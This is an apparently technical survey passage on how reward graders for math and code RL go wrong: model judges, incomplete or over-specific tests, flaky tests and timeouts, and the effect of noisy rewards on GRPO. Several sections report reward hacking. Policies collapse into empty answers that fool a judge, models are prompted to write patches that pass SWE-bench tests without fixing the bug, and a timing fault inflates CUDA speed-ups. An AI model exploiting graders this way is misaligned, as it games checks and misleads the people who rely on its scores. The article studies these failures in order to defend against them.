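Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B-Ia as the second grader. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was still at its highest, 21.7%, in the final steps. They give two reasons why graders that output a verdict directly should be harder to fool. First, when a grader writes out long reasoning before deciding, a deceptive answer can steer that reasoning towards acceptance. Second, training a grader to output only a verdict teaches it only to separate right answers from wrong ones, which may make it less sensitive to irrelevant wording.

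Both reasons are plausible, but xVerify differs from the other graders in its training data as well as its output. Its annotators marked a response wrong if it never settled on an answer, or if it was irrelevant but happened to contain the right one. These examples could have taught it to reject junk responses. TinyV and its slower reasoning version would make a cleaner comparison, because they differ mainly in whether they reason before giving a verdict. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's false positive rate.

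A judge that gives a direct verdict can still be exploited. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy trained on MATH against a judge with a binary verdict collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty responses. Fine-tuning the judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted cut average false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. A new search still found inputs that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

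### Model graders in evaluation

The case for a model grader is stronger for evaluating a finished model than for training one. An evaluation doesn't reward the tested model for fooling the grader, so occasional false positives don't multiply as they can in training, unless the model has already learned to exploit a similar grader. In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) propose replacing symbolic comparison with a language model altogether. They argue that symbolic methods can't handle the many ways models write answers, and they present failures from two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL.

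Other evaluations use a model only for answers that are hard to grade with rules. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025) compared the numerical answers to AIME and AMC problems directly, and used GPT-4.1 to grade the more complicated answers in MATH500. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) graded research-level problems with a SymPy-based checker, then had a model re-examine the answers the checker rejected. Re-examining only rejected answers can raise a score but not lower it, so a comparison between models is fair only if every model's rejected answers are re-examined.

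### When to add a model, and what to monitor

Rules are enough when the answers are integers or simple expressions that a parser such as Math-Verify handles well. A team that still uses string matching should switch to a parser before adding a model. It should then read a few hundred of the policy's answers that the rules rejected. If few of them are correct, a model can recover little and will have many chances to accept wrong answers.

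A hybrid is worth its cost when correct answers often contain words, units or unfamiliar notation, and discarding those problems would leave out skills the policy should learn. The second grader also has to be cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $2 per thousand responses for GPT-4o. In a run like Huang and colleagues', with 8,192 rollouts per step, using it to grade the half that were rejected would have cost nearly $9 per step.

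The evidence favors a small grader that gives its verdict directly, but each grader should be tested on empty, meaningless and deceptive answers before use. If it accepts none of 300 such answers, the rate at which it accepts similar ones is probably below 1%. A simple rule can also reject empty or absurdly long answers before they reach the model. Requiring two models to agree would remove some false positives, though fewer than if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided only about two independent votes.

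During training, the most useful thing to record is whether the rules or the model accepted each rollout. Adding the model can introduce new false positives only through the answers it accepts, so the share of rewards it supplies shows where to look for them. The rules' own acceptance rate is a second measurement that needs no extra computation. A different, stronger grader can also compute an oracle reward on a sample of problems as a further check. If the total reward rises while the rules accept no more than before, the policy may be writing correct answers in a new notation or wrong answers that the model accepts. Reading the answers that only the model accepted will usually show which.

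## Grading code with tests that are incomplete or wrong

Gupta and Joshi report that, unlike rule-based math graders, the tests that grade code mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Each test runs a program on one input, so a program can pass all the tests and still fail on other inputs. Some tests instead reject correct programs because they require something not stated in the task.

### How tests become a reward

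The policy may see some of the tests. In MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, each prompt includes a few tests. HumanEval's prompts contain only the opening of the function and a description of what it should do, and the tests stay hidden, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). Hidden tests make a better reward, because a program written to fit the visible tests can pass them and fail all others.

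SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug reports from real Python projects, grades each repair with two sets of hidden tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass after a correct repair. The second set checks that the repair hasn't broken anything else, using tests that pass both before and after a correct repair. A repair succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

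This all-or-nothing rule is standard, but a grader can instead give a reward equal to the fraction of tests a program passes. Partial credit helps on hard problems. If the best of eight rollouts passes nine tests out of ten and the others pass fewer, the all-or-nothing rule gives eight zeros, which provide no learning signal for GRPO. But partial credit also rewards programs that don't attempt the task. Suppose a function must decide whether a number is prime, and seven of its ten tests use numbers that aren't. A program that always returns "no" earns 0.7, and GRPO will reinforce it in any group with a lower average.

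Each test also needs a way to judge the output. The simplest is to compare it with a stored output, which works if only one output is valid. If a task asks for any two numbers in the list 1, 4, 6, 9 that add up to 10, and the dataset stores 4 and 6, the comparison rejects 1 and 9. A custom checker, a small program written for the task, can instead check that the two numbers add up to 10. It must also check that both are in the list, or it will accept 3 and 7.

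### A wrong program that passes three tests

One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) show a wrong solution that ChatGPT wrote. A shortened version is:

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the function body produces the right answer. The second turns it back into a set, which doesn't keep its elements in order. The table shows three of the problem's original tests and one that Liu and colleagues added.

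| Input | Correct output | Program's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[4,3,2,8]`, `[]` | `[]` | `[]` | Pass |
| `[5,3,2,8]`, `[3,2]` | `[2,3]` | `[2,3]` | Pass |
| `[4,3,2,8]`, `[3,2,4]` | `[2,3,4]` | `[2,3,4]` | Pass |
| `[6,8,1]`, `[6,8,1]` (added) | `[1,6,8]` | `[8,1,6]` | Fail |

The program passes the first three tests because of how Python stores small sets. The standard version of Python gives a small set eight slots and places each whole number according to its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 0 to 7 therefore come out in increasing order, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first. All three tests have an 8 in the first list but not in the second. Adding 8 to the second list of the third test would have exposed the bug.

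If the grader runs only the first three tests, this program gets the same reward as a correct one. In a group of eight with four correct programs, two copies of this buggy one and two that fail the tests, all six accepted programs have an advantage of +0.58. Training therefore makes both the buggy program and the correct ones more likely.

### Tests that reject correct programs

If the problem had asked for the shared elements without specifying an order, `[8,1,6]` would be correct and the fourth test would be too strict. Whether a test is too strict depends on what the task asks for. The table lists some common cases.

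| What the test requires | A correct result it rejects | A fairer test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of an error message | `Not found` for `not found` | Check the type of error |
| A particular order | `[3,2]` for `[2,3]` | Sort both lists before comparing |
| Exact decimal digits | `0.30000000000000004` for `0.3` | Allow a small difference |
| One of several valid outputs | 1 and 9 for 4 and 6 | Use a custom checker |
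| An internal name from the original solution | A repair that uses another name | Test what the program does |

The last case is common in tests taken from real projects, because the developers wrote them for one particular fix. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The bug report is a request to show type hints in a diagram, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the report never mentions. A working fix without a function of that name fails before any test can run.

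In another example, SymPy's developers fixed three bugs in one function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

These examples are from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI chose in 2024 after having three engineers review each candidate. In a second audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced unstated implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour missing from the description. Another 5.1% had other problems.

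OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often failed, and unfair tests are one cause of failure, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which means at least about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty.

Over-specific tests also reward a model for remembering the original repair. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which release had introduced it. In training, such a test would give full reward to rollouts that guessed or remembered the parameter's name and would penalise equally good repairs that didn't use it.

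### How often tests accept wrong programs

Liu and colleagues made the first large measurement of the effect of incomplete tests with EvalPlus, which raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 to 764. When they retested 26 models, the share of problems solved fell, in relative terms, by up to 19.3% with one attempt per problem and by up to 28.9% when a model had 100 attempts and needed only one to pass. GPT-4's score, for example, dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%.

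The longer test suites also changed the ranking. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the new ones, so the old tests had inflated some models' scores more than others'.

Tests for whole software projects have similar gaps. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) prompted a language model to write patches (changes to the code) that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference patch (the project's own fix) on more inputs. The table gives the share of tasks where at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

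| Model writing the patches | Different on any input | Different on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing any of the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the study reported a rate of 28.6% for Sonnet 4, or 14 tasks. Rajan withdrew that figure after finding that on three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed were the reference repair or trivial rewrites of it, which the tests were right to accept. Gupta and Joshi still cite a figure of 28.5%.

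The second column is the safer measure of wrong patches, because a patch that differs only on inputs not mentioned in the bug report may be a valid alternative. All the rates come from a small sample covering two of the benchmark's 12 projects. They also depend on the model that wrote the patches, which is why the same tests have rates of both 22.4% and 57.8%.

#### Wrong programs in real training data

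A model that tries to pass without solving the problem can reveal wrong solutions that the tests accept, but an ordinary policy may submit far fewer of them. Rajan therefore also examined patches that were included in public training sets because they passed their tests. From the data behind the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B, Rajan ran 873 patches that weren't identical to the reference. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case the bug report describes. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as changes in formatting.

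The same method found that 5.4% of patches in data from R2E-Gym were wrong, as were 2.3% in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. Most of the wrong patches in NVIDIA's data were partial fixes or broke something else. No person checked these verdicts, and three model reviews of the R2E-Gym data gave rates between 6.4% and 10.5%. Still, a few percent is a better estimate for ordinary rollouts than the 22% to 58% of tasks on which a model deliberately trying to get a wrong patch accepted could do so.

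### Training on leaky tests

Wrong programs in the training data don't necessarily make the policy worse. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, specifying the main analyses in advance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps of GRPO, with five runs on each of two test suites. One was the original suite, with about three tests per task, and the other was the extra tests from MBPP+, EvalPlus's extension of the benchmark, with about 105. The tasks, prompts and settings were the same for both.

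The runs on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On 292 held-out tasks, which Zhang graded with the extra tests, they scored 0.20 points lower, so almost none of the additional reward reflected better programming.

The experiment rules out a large loss of ability, but a smaller loss that still matters remains possible. The 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.42 points in favour of the original tests to 0.74 in favour of the extra ones. Both groups of runs gained only about two points over the starting model, so a loss of 0.7 points would be about a third of the gain.

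#### Why the false positives did little harm

Zhang found that about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and that this share stayed roughly level throughout training. The model already made the same kinds of mistakes before training. On the task where faulty programs passed most persistently, the 55 accepted programs with real bugs were all different, so the policy hadn't settled on one faulty solution.

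GRPO helps explain this, because it doesn't favour a wrong program over a correct one when both pass in the same group. It pushes the model harder towards wrong programs when every accepted program in a group is wrong. In 11.9% of groups with at least one accepted program, every program failed the extra tests.

Some of those programs were correct. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed bugs in 47.6%. The rest failed for other reasons, including extra tests that rejected correct code, invalid inputs and limits on time or memory. Zhang's estimate started at 68.8% and fell as the review uncovered more faults in the extra tests. The final figure means that roughly 7% of all rewards on the original tests went to programs with confirmed bugs.

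Two other small models showed the same pattern of leaks during training. When Zhang doubled the length of their training, the share of groups with only false positives didn't grow, although for one model the test was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, so the result is weak evidence about large models that repair whole projects. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) deliberately added grading errors on Python tasks to study their effect. They expect test coverage to get worse as problems get harder.

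### When the reward measures speed

Some code graders also reward speed, and a timing fault can inflate the reward even if the correctness tests are sound. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite 250 GPU programs so that they run faster. The paper's original abstract reported an average speed-up of 17.7 times and a maximum of 449 times.

DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) benefited from a fault in the timing code, making the overall speed-up appear to be 18 times. After an outside user also reported benchmarking errors, the team said it had corrected the timing. The current version of the paper gives an average speed-up of 3.12 times, a median of 1.42 and a maximum of 120.

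The median is the best summary of the corrected results, because a few extreme cases raise the average. In the program with the 120-fold speed-up, one benchmark setting allows the entire computation to be skipped. The median also fits the user's tests of five programs, which showed speed-ups below 1.5 after the user corrected the measurements and removed other unfair advantages.

### Adding tests without adding errors

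The obvious repair for an incomplete test suite is to add tests, but under the all-or-nothing rule a single wrong test rejects every correct program. If each of n tests has an independent chance q of being wrong, the chance that a task has at least one wrong test is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each test independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a task has at least one wrong test is 3% with three tests and 65% with 105. Real errors tend to cluster in certain tasks, which lowers these figures, but a long test suite still needs much more accurate tests than a short one to keep that chance low.

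EvalPlus reduces this risk by generating inputs and running the reference solution on them to get the expected outputs. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT read each reference solution and write about 30 inputs. A program then made small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, to produce about 1,000 more. For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers also wrote conditions that discard invalid inputs, such as a negative number where the function expects a positive one.

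A test made this way agrees with the reference solution, so it is only as good as that solution. HumanEval's original solution for validating dates contained this condition for months with 30 days:

```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition rejects the 31st of every month, including valid dates such as December 31. A test generated from this solution with one of those valid dates would fail correct programs. Liu and colleagues found 18 defective solutions in HumanEval (ten with faulty logic, five that missed unusual inputs and three that were too slow) and rewrote all the solutions before using them.

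#### Choosing tests by the wrong programs they catch

A much smaller set of tests can do almost the same job. Liu and colleagues cut the average from 764 tests to 16, and GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its 76.2% on the full set. They compared several ways of choosing which tests to keep:

| Tests kept | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| Original HumanEval tests only | 88.4% |
| Enough to run every branch of the reference solution | 86.0% |
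| Enough to catch small bugs planted in the reference solution | 82.9% |
| Enough to catch wrong programs written by other models | 78.7% |
| All 764 | 76.2% |

Choosing tests that run every branch of the code, a common measure of thorough testing, removed little of the inflation. Choosing tests that catch wrong programs from other models worked best, presumably because models make similar mistakes. Anyone building a training set can do this by sampling programs from several models, finding those that fail a long test suite, and keeping the tests that catch them.

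#### Running every new test on good and bad programs

A new test should pass on correct programs and fail on at least one wrong one. Rajan showed that both checks are needed when a language model writes the whole test, including the expected result. Of 105 such tests with a clear outcome, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Causes included a wrong import path and an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. Without the first check, adding these tests would have replaced false positives with false negatives, because the tests reject correct programs.

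Tests that passed on the reference solution often missed the bug they were meant to catch. A language model judged whether each test would block a particular wrong patch, and Rajan then ran the tests to find out. For tests that had passed on the reference solution, running them could settle 42 of the model's positive verdicts, and 16 of those were wrong. In a run that skipped the check against the reference solution, the model judged seven tasks repaired, and execution confirmed one.

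A later version of the process, which runs the code for both checks, has worked better. For 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data, Rajan now has a test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails.

The reference patch can't reveal every over-specific test, though. The pylint test that imports `get_annotation` passes on the reference because the reference defines that function. Finding such a test requires several correct solutions by different authors. Contest sites have many accepted submissions for each problem, so DeepSeek-AI could use them to filter its generated tests, but most bug reports have only one known repair.

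Outputs known to be wrong can also be used to test a grader that checks results instead of running code. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks and corrupted them in simple ways, such as rescaling the numbers or shuffling rows. Five of the graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. This check needs no language model, and it found faults that language models had missed in attempts to fool the same graders.

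#### Repairing the worst suites first

False positives are concentrated in a few tasks, so a team with little time doesn't have to rewrite every test suite. In Zhang's experiment, about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests came from 18 of the 250 training tasks.

Zhang could largely identify these tasks before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counting how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. On the 77 tasks where this check found such programs, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests during training, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The check can miss hard tasks, because the untrained model may pass the original tests only once or twice in 16 attempts.

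Someone still has to read the programs behind the highest counts. Some of the 18 tasks ranked high because the extra tests were wrong, and replacing the original tests with the extra ones would have made the reward worse.

Repairing a whole benchmark by hand takes a lot of work and doesn't catch every error. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Afterwards, Rajan still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. For each of the 23, Rajan produced a test that rejects the wrong patch and accepts the reference patch.

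## Timeouts, flaky tests and crashes counted as wrong answers

A correct program can fail complete and correct tests if the machine runs out of memory while running them. In math, a parser can raise an exception, or a comparison can reach its time limit. In either subject, the grading process can crash. None of these events shows that the answer is wrong, but the training algorithm needs a number and most grading code returns 0, so the policy loses reward because of a fault in the grading system.

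The math grader in AReaL, a training system from inclusionAI, handles timeouts, dead worker processes and other exceptions separately. It labels each result "timeout" or "error" and logs a warning, but it passes on only a score of 0. Such cases can be common. The cascade that Xin tested returned no verdict on about one in eight rewrites.

### Time limits in math graders

The basic reward manager in verl, which calls the grader, scores rollouts one at a time, so one slow call stops the whole training run. According to comments in its code, the cause can be a slow symbolic comparison or a regular expression that tries an enormous number of ways to match a long, degenerate response. There is no time limit by default, but if one is set, a rollout that exceeds it scores 0 and grading continues.

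The time limit relies on an operating-system alarm signal, which Python can set up only in a program's main thread. (Threads are sequences of instructions that run side by side within one program.) If the manager runs in another thread, the code drops the user's limit without a warning.

Math-Verify uses the same alarm, which raises an error when used outside the main thread. verl's newer reward code calls graders from a pool of threads, and a user reported that Math-Verify's reward was 0 in this mode. The contributor yyDing1 (2025) cited that report when proposing to run graders in separate processes, each of which has its own main thread. verl's *Reward Loop* now documents this option.

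An earlier repair to verl's Math-Verify code turned off the library's time limits. That stopped the errors, but MaxwellJryao, in *[reward] fix*, pointed out that a difficult answer could then hang the grader indefinitely. MaxwellJryao proposed running Math-Verify in four subprocesses, with a fallback time limit of 30 seconds. An automated reviewer found that if Math-Verify wasn't installed, the new code would catch the resulting error and silently give every rollout a score of 0. MaxwellJryao then added logging.

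Another weakness of the fallback limit is that its 30 seconds include time spent waiting for a free subprocess. Suppose 32 comparisons arrive together and each takes 5 seconds. The four subprocesses finish the last eight after 35 or 40 seconds, so those eight exceed the limit even though none was unusually slow.

Timeouts caused by the answer itself recur whenever the policy gives that answer. Long, complicated expressions cause most of these timeouts, so scoring them as 0 discourages the policy from writing such expressions, even when they are correct.

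### Rewards for references that cannot be parsed

The accuracy reward in Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, had the opposite fault and gave a rollout 1 if it couldn't parse the reference answer. *Fail to parse gold solution* (Lynnzake, 2025) quotes a comment in the code explaining that "we reward 1 to skip this example".

The comment was right about the GRPO update. All the rollouts in a group share a reference, so they get equal rewards when it fails to parse, and equal rewards produce no update. A default of 0 or 0.5 would have the same effect, but the logged reward depends on the default. The table assumes that the parser fails on 30% of the references and that the policy solves 40% of the other problems.

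| Treatment of problems with an unparseable reference | Average reward in the log |
|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 58% |
| Reward 0.5 | 43% |
| Reward 0 | 28% |
| Left out | 40% |

In early 2025, agulati18's *Solution for Potential Inflation of Reward Metrics for Unparseable Go…* proposed a default reward of 0.5 for problems whose reference answer can't be parsed. agulati18 argued against leaving these problems out because they might be harder than average, in which case the score on the rest would overstate the model's ability. That is a fair objection if the score is meant to measure overall ability. Two models tested on the same problems would lose the same ones, because whether a reference parses doesn't depend on the model. This answers agulati18's other objection, that two models could fail on different numbers of problems, making their scores hard to compare.

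The failures were sometimes very common, and one user, Lynnzake, saw the warning constantly while training a small Qwen model. Other users traced the same symptom to a dataset with an empty "solution" column and to a default setting that removed columns before the reward function could read them. If every reference is missing, the log shows a perfect accuracy reward and the policy learns nothing from it.

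On April 1, 2025, Open-R1 changed the default reward from 1 to `None`, which marks the reward as missing. In *Fix accuracy reward for math*, lewtun (2025) explained that the old default had made the untrained model's accuracy look high. The code had also searched references only for LaTeX, so it could miss a plain `6` and reward every answer to that problem. The same change fixed that search and corrected the order of the arguments to `verify`.

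In version 0.25.0 of TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement-learning library, the accuracy reward compared answers as normalised text when it couldn't parse them, according to Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*. By version 1.3.0, it returned `None` when it couldn't parse the reference answer.

When a reward function returns `None` for a rollout, TRL ignores that function but may still use the rollout. NVlabs' *GDPO* quotes the line in TRL 0.18.0 that adds up each rollout's rewards. The line skips missing values, so a rollout whose only reward is missing gets a total of 0. This is harmless if the reference is at fault, because all eight rollouts get 0. But if a custom grader returns `None` for a single rollout after a crash, that rollout gets the same 0 as a wrong answer. Hugging Face's trainer code, *grpo_trainer.py*, warns the user only when every reward function has returned `None` for a rollout,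 so a run that also rewards formatting would give no warning that the accuracy reward was missing.

Parsing every reference before training avoids the problem. A reviewer of lewtun's change suggested filtering the datasets in this way.

### Why correct programs fail some of the time

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same program. Flakiness is more likely in training than in ordinary software development because hundreds or thousands of sandboxes may run at once.

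| Cause | Example of a false failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A test waits one second for a task that takes two on a busy machine | Wait for the task to finish |
| Shared state | Two rollouts write to the same temporary file | Give each rollout its own container |
| Network access | A test downloads a file while the server is down | Store a local copy |
| Memory limit | A brief peak exceeds the limit, and the system kills the program | Allow some headroom |
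| Load | Too many sandboxes start together, and all of them slow down | Limit how many run at once |

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, reran candidate software-engineering training tasks three times and discarded those with inconsistent results, which removed 6.8% of the tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench. To make network access repeatable, they also used a fixed copy of the package repository and replayed recorded web responses.

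Fixed copies also protect against slower changes, such as updates to outside packages. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. They note that such benchmarks can go wrong when package updates change the environment. Repairing the defects, which also included problems with instructions and tests, raised scores by up to 12 points.

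#### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a task has 20 tests, and each one fails a correct program 0.5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one test fails is

$$1-0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

A grader that requires every test to pass would therefore reject a correct program about once in ten runs. These false failures would create a misleading training signal in 55% of groups of eight attempts at a task that the policy always solves.

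Rerunning the whole suite after a failure, and accepting the program if it passes, cuts the rejection rate to 0.095², or about 0.9%. Rerunning only the failed tests cuts it to about 0.05%, because the same test would have to fail twice. The second method works only if the tests don't depend on one another, since a test may need a file that an earlier test created.

Failures caused by load aren't independent. Suppose the machine is overloaded 19% of the time, and half of all correct programs fail during an overload. The overall failure rate is again 9.5%, but an immediate rerun happens under the same load. Both runs then fail 4.75% of the time (0.19 × 0.5 × 0.5), about five times the rate for independent failures. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), which ran each test 10,000 times per software release on a computing cluster, notes that repeated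 runs may be correlated because of competition between jobs, scheduling and file caches. A rerun therefore helps more if it happens later or on another machine.

#### What a rerun filter misses

Three consistent runs are weak evidence that a task is reliable. The suite with a 9.5% false failure rate would pass three times in a row 74% of the time, so a filter like the one Li and colleagues used would usually keep it. The 6.8% and 9.4% figures are therefore probably underestimates.

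Some tests are also flaky on one machine and stable on another. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that an earlier study had found to be flaky. Only 62 (45.3%) gave mixed results on new hardware, and 61 of the others passed every time in up to 100 runs. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) acknowledges that its own reruns used a single configuration and would have missed failures that occur only when resources are short. A filter should therefore run on the training cluster, with as many sandboxes active as during training.

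### How computing resources change scores

In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and tasks under six resource settings. The score was 6 percentage points higher with the most resources than with the fewest (p < 0.01).

According to ZenML, a machine-learning software company, the strictest setting treated each task's stated memory and processor allocation as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard maximum. A brief peak in memory use could therefore kill a program. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) reports an infrastructure error rate of 5.8% at this setting.

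Raising the resource limit up to about three times the stated allocation mainly prevented false failures. Raising it further let the model solve tasks by methods that needed more resources, which made the benchmark easier. Anthropic advises setting the hard limit at about three times the guaranteed allocation.

A six-point difference is large compared with chance variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Averaging several runs reduces that variation, but it doesn't remove a difference caused by memory limits.

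Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method for setting limits. Its developers ran the tasks with a lot of headroom, then chose limits that didn't affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

### What to do with a missing verdict

Dropping rollouts that have no verdict can bias training. Suppose a model generates eight rollouts for a coding task. Four use a quick heuristic, and two of those are correct. The other four use a slower exhaustive search that is always correct, but three time out because the machine is overloaded. The table shows the total advantage for each method.

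| Treatment of the three timeouts | Four quick programs | Four slow programs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | −2.31 | +2.31 |
| Scored as 0 | +1.03 | −1.03 |
| Dropped before calculating advantages | −0.82 | +0.82 |

Scoring the timeouts as 0 reverses the update, so training favours the method that is right only half the time. Dropping them keeps the update in the right direction but reduces the push towards the better method by about two-thirds. If all four slow programs had timed out, the policy would have learned nothing about the exhaustive search from this group.

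Dropping crashed rollouts also favours short rollouts, because each command a coding agent issues is another chance to crash the sandbox. If that chance is 0.5% per command, crashes remove 5% of rollouts with 10 commands and 22% of those with 50, so the policy gets less feedback on long solutions.

Some timeouts are caused by the policy's program, such as one with an infinite loop, and should get 0. To check whether the program caused a timeout, the grader can run the reference solution on the same machine immediately afterward. If the reference finishes normally, the policy's program probably caused the timeout. If the reference also times out, the grader should run the policy's program again later and drop the rollout only if there is still no verdict.

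Rerunning is better than dropping because it usually recovers the verdict, and only failures need a second run. But it also gives faulty programs another chance. If a timing bug makes a program fail half the time, the program would pass at least one of two runs 75% of the time. Limiting reruns to timeouts, crashes and tests already known to be flaky reduces this risk.

Quarantining a flaky test, which means leaving it out of the reward, works well if other tests check the same behaviour. If none do, programs with the bug it was meant to catch will start to pass, so it is safer to repair the test or remove the task. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) reports that JavaScript developers sometimes restrict a test to environments where it works. This is a good alternative if the training sandbox can provide such an environment.

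Time limits should be based on the reference solution's run time under training load. A limit of ten times that run time, such as 4 seconds for a reference that takes 0.4 seconds, leaves room for slower correct programs. A single limit for all tasks will be too short for some and wastefully long for others. When speed is part of the task, as in programming contests, the grader can measure processor time, which excludes most of the time a program spends waiting for other jobs.

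All of these remedies require the grader to record why a verdict is missing. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a TRL reward function can log metrics during training, so it could record the share of rollouts that ended in a timeout, a crash or an unparseable reference. An alert on a sudden rise in that share would catch an overloaded cluster within a few steps. If Math-Verify were failing in every worker thread, the share would be close to 100% from the first step, which would rule out hard problems as the cause of the zero rewards.

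## What random grading errors do to learning

Grading errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the rollout is correct, and not on the problem or the wording. An overloaded machine that sometimes fails correct programs comes close to this, because its mistakes have little to do with what the policy wrote. Few real grading errors are completely random, but random errors are the easiest kind to analyse, and researchers can add them to a reliable grader in any amount.

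### Why a noisy reward still points the right way

Let c be 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one. The grader accepts a correct rollout with probability R (its recall) and an incorrect one with probability F (its false positive rate). The expected reward, meaning the average over many gradings, is then

$$E[r \mid c] = F + (R-F)\,c = F + Jc$$

where J is Youden's J. A correct rollout expects a reward of R, and an incorrect one expects F.

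GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If a share p of the group is correct, the expected average is F + Jp, which leaves

$$(F + Jc) - (F + Jp) = J(c-p)$$

A perfect grader would give c − p. Random grading errors multiply this signal by J. The false positive rate does not appear as a separate term because it raises the expected reward of every rollout equally.

The string matcher that Huang and colleagues tested had a recall of 0.86. With a false positive rate of 0.01, its J is 0.86 − 0.01 = 0.85. In a group where half the rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.86 for correct rollouts and 0.01 for incorrect ones. Subtracting the group average leaves average advantages of +0.425 and −0.425, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under a perfect grader. The policy should therefore need about 18% more steps to learn the same amount.

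#### The effect of dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and grading errors change that too. Rad and colleagues show that in a very large group, the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect rollouts is

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = F + Jp$$

where q is the share of rollouts that the grader accepts. The table compares two graders that both have J = 0.85. One mostly errs by rejecting (R = 0.86, F = 0.01) and the other by accepting (R = 0.99, F = 0.14). Each figure is the size of the gap as a percentage of what a perfect grader would give.

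| Rollouts that are correct | Rejecting grader, group of 8 | Rejecting grader, very large group | Accepting grader, group of 8 | Accepting grader, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 83% | 74% | 48% |
| 50% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 95% | 74% | 48% | 85% | 83% |

On a problem that the policy nearly always solves, an accurate grader would give almost every answer the same verdict. The standard deviation would therefore be small, and dividing by it would magnify the few differences. False negatives add variation, which reduces that magnification. False positives do the same on problems that the policy rarely solves, where it has the most to learn. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so under it the figure would be 85% in every cell.

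### From one update to a whole training run

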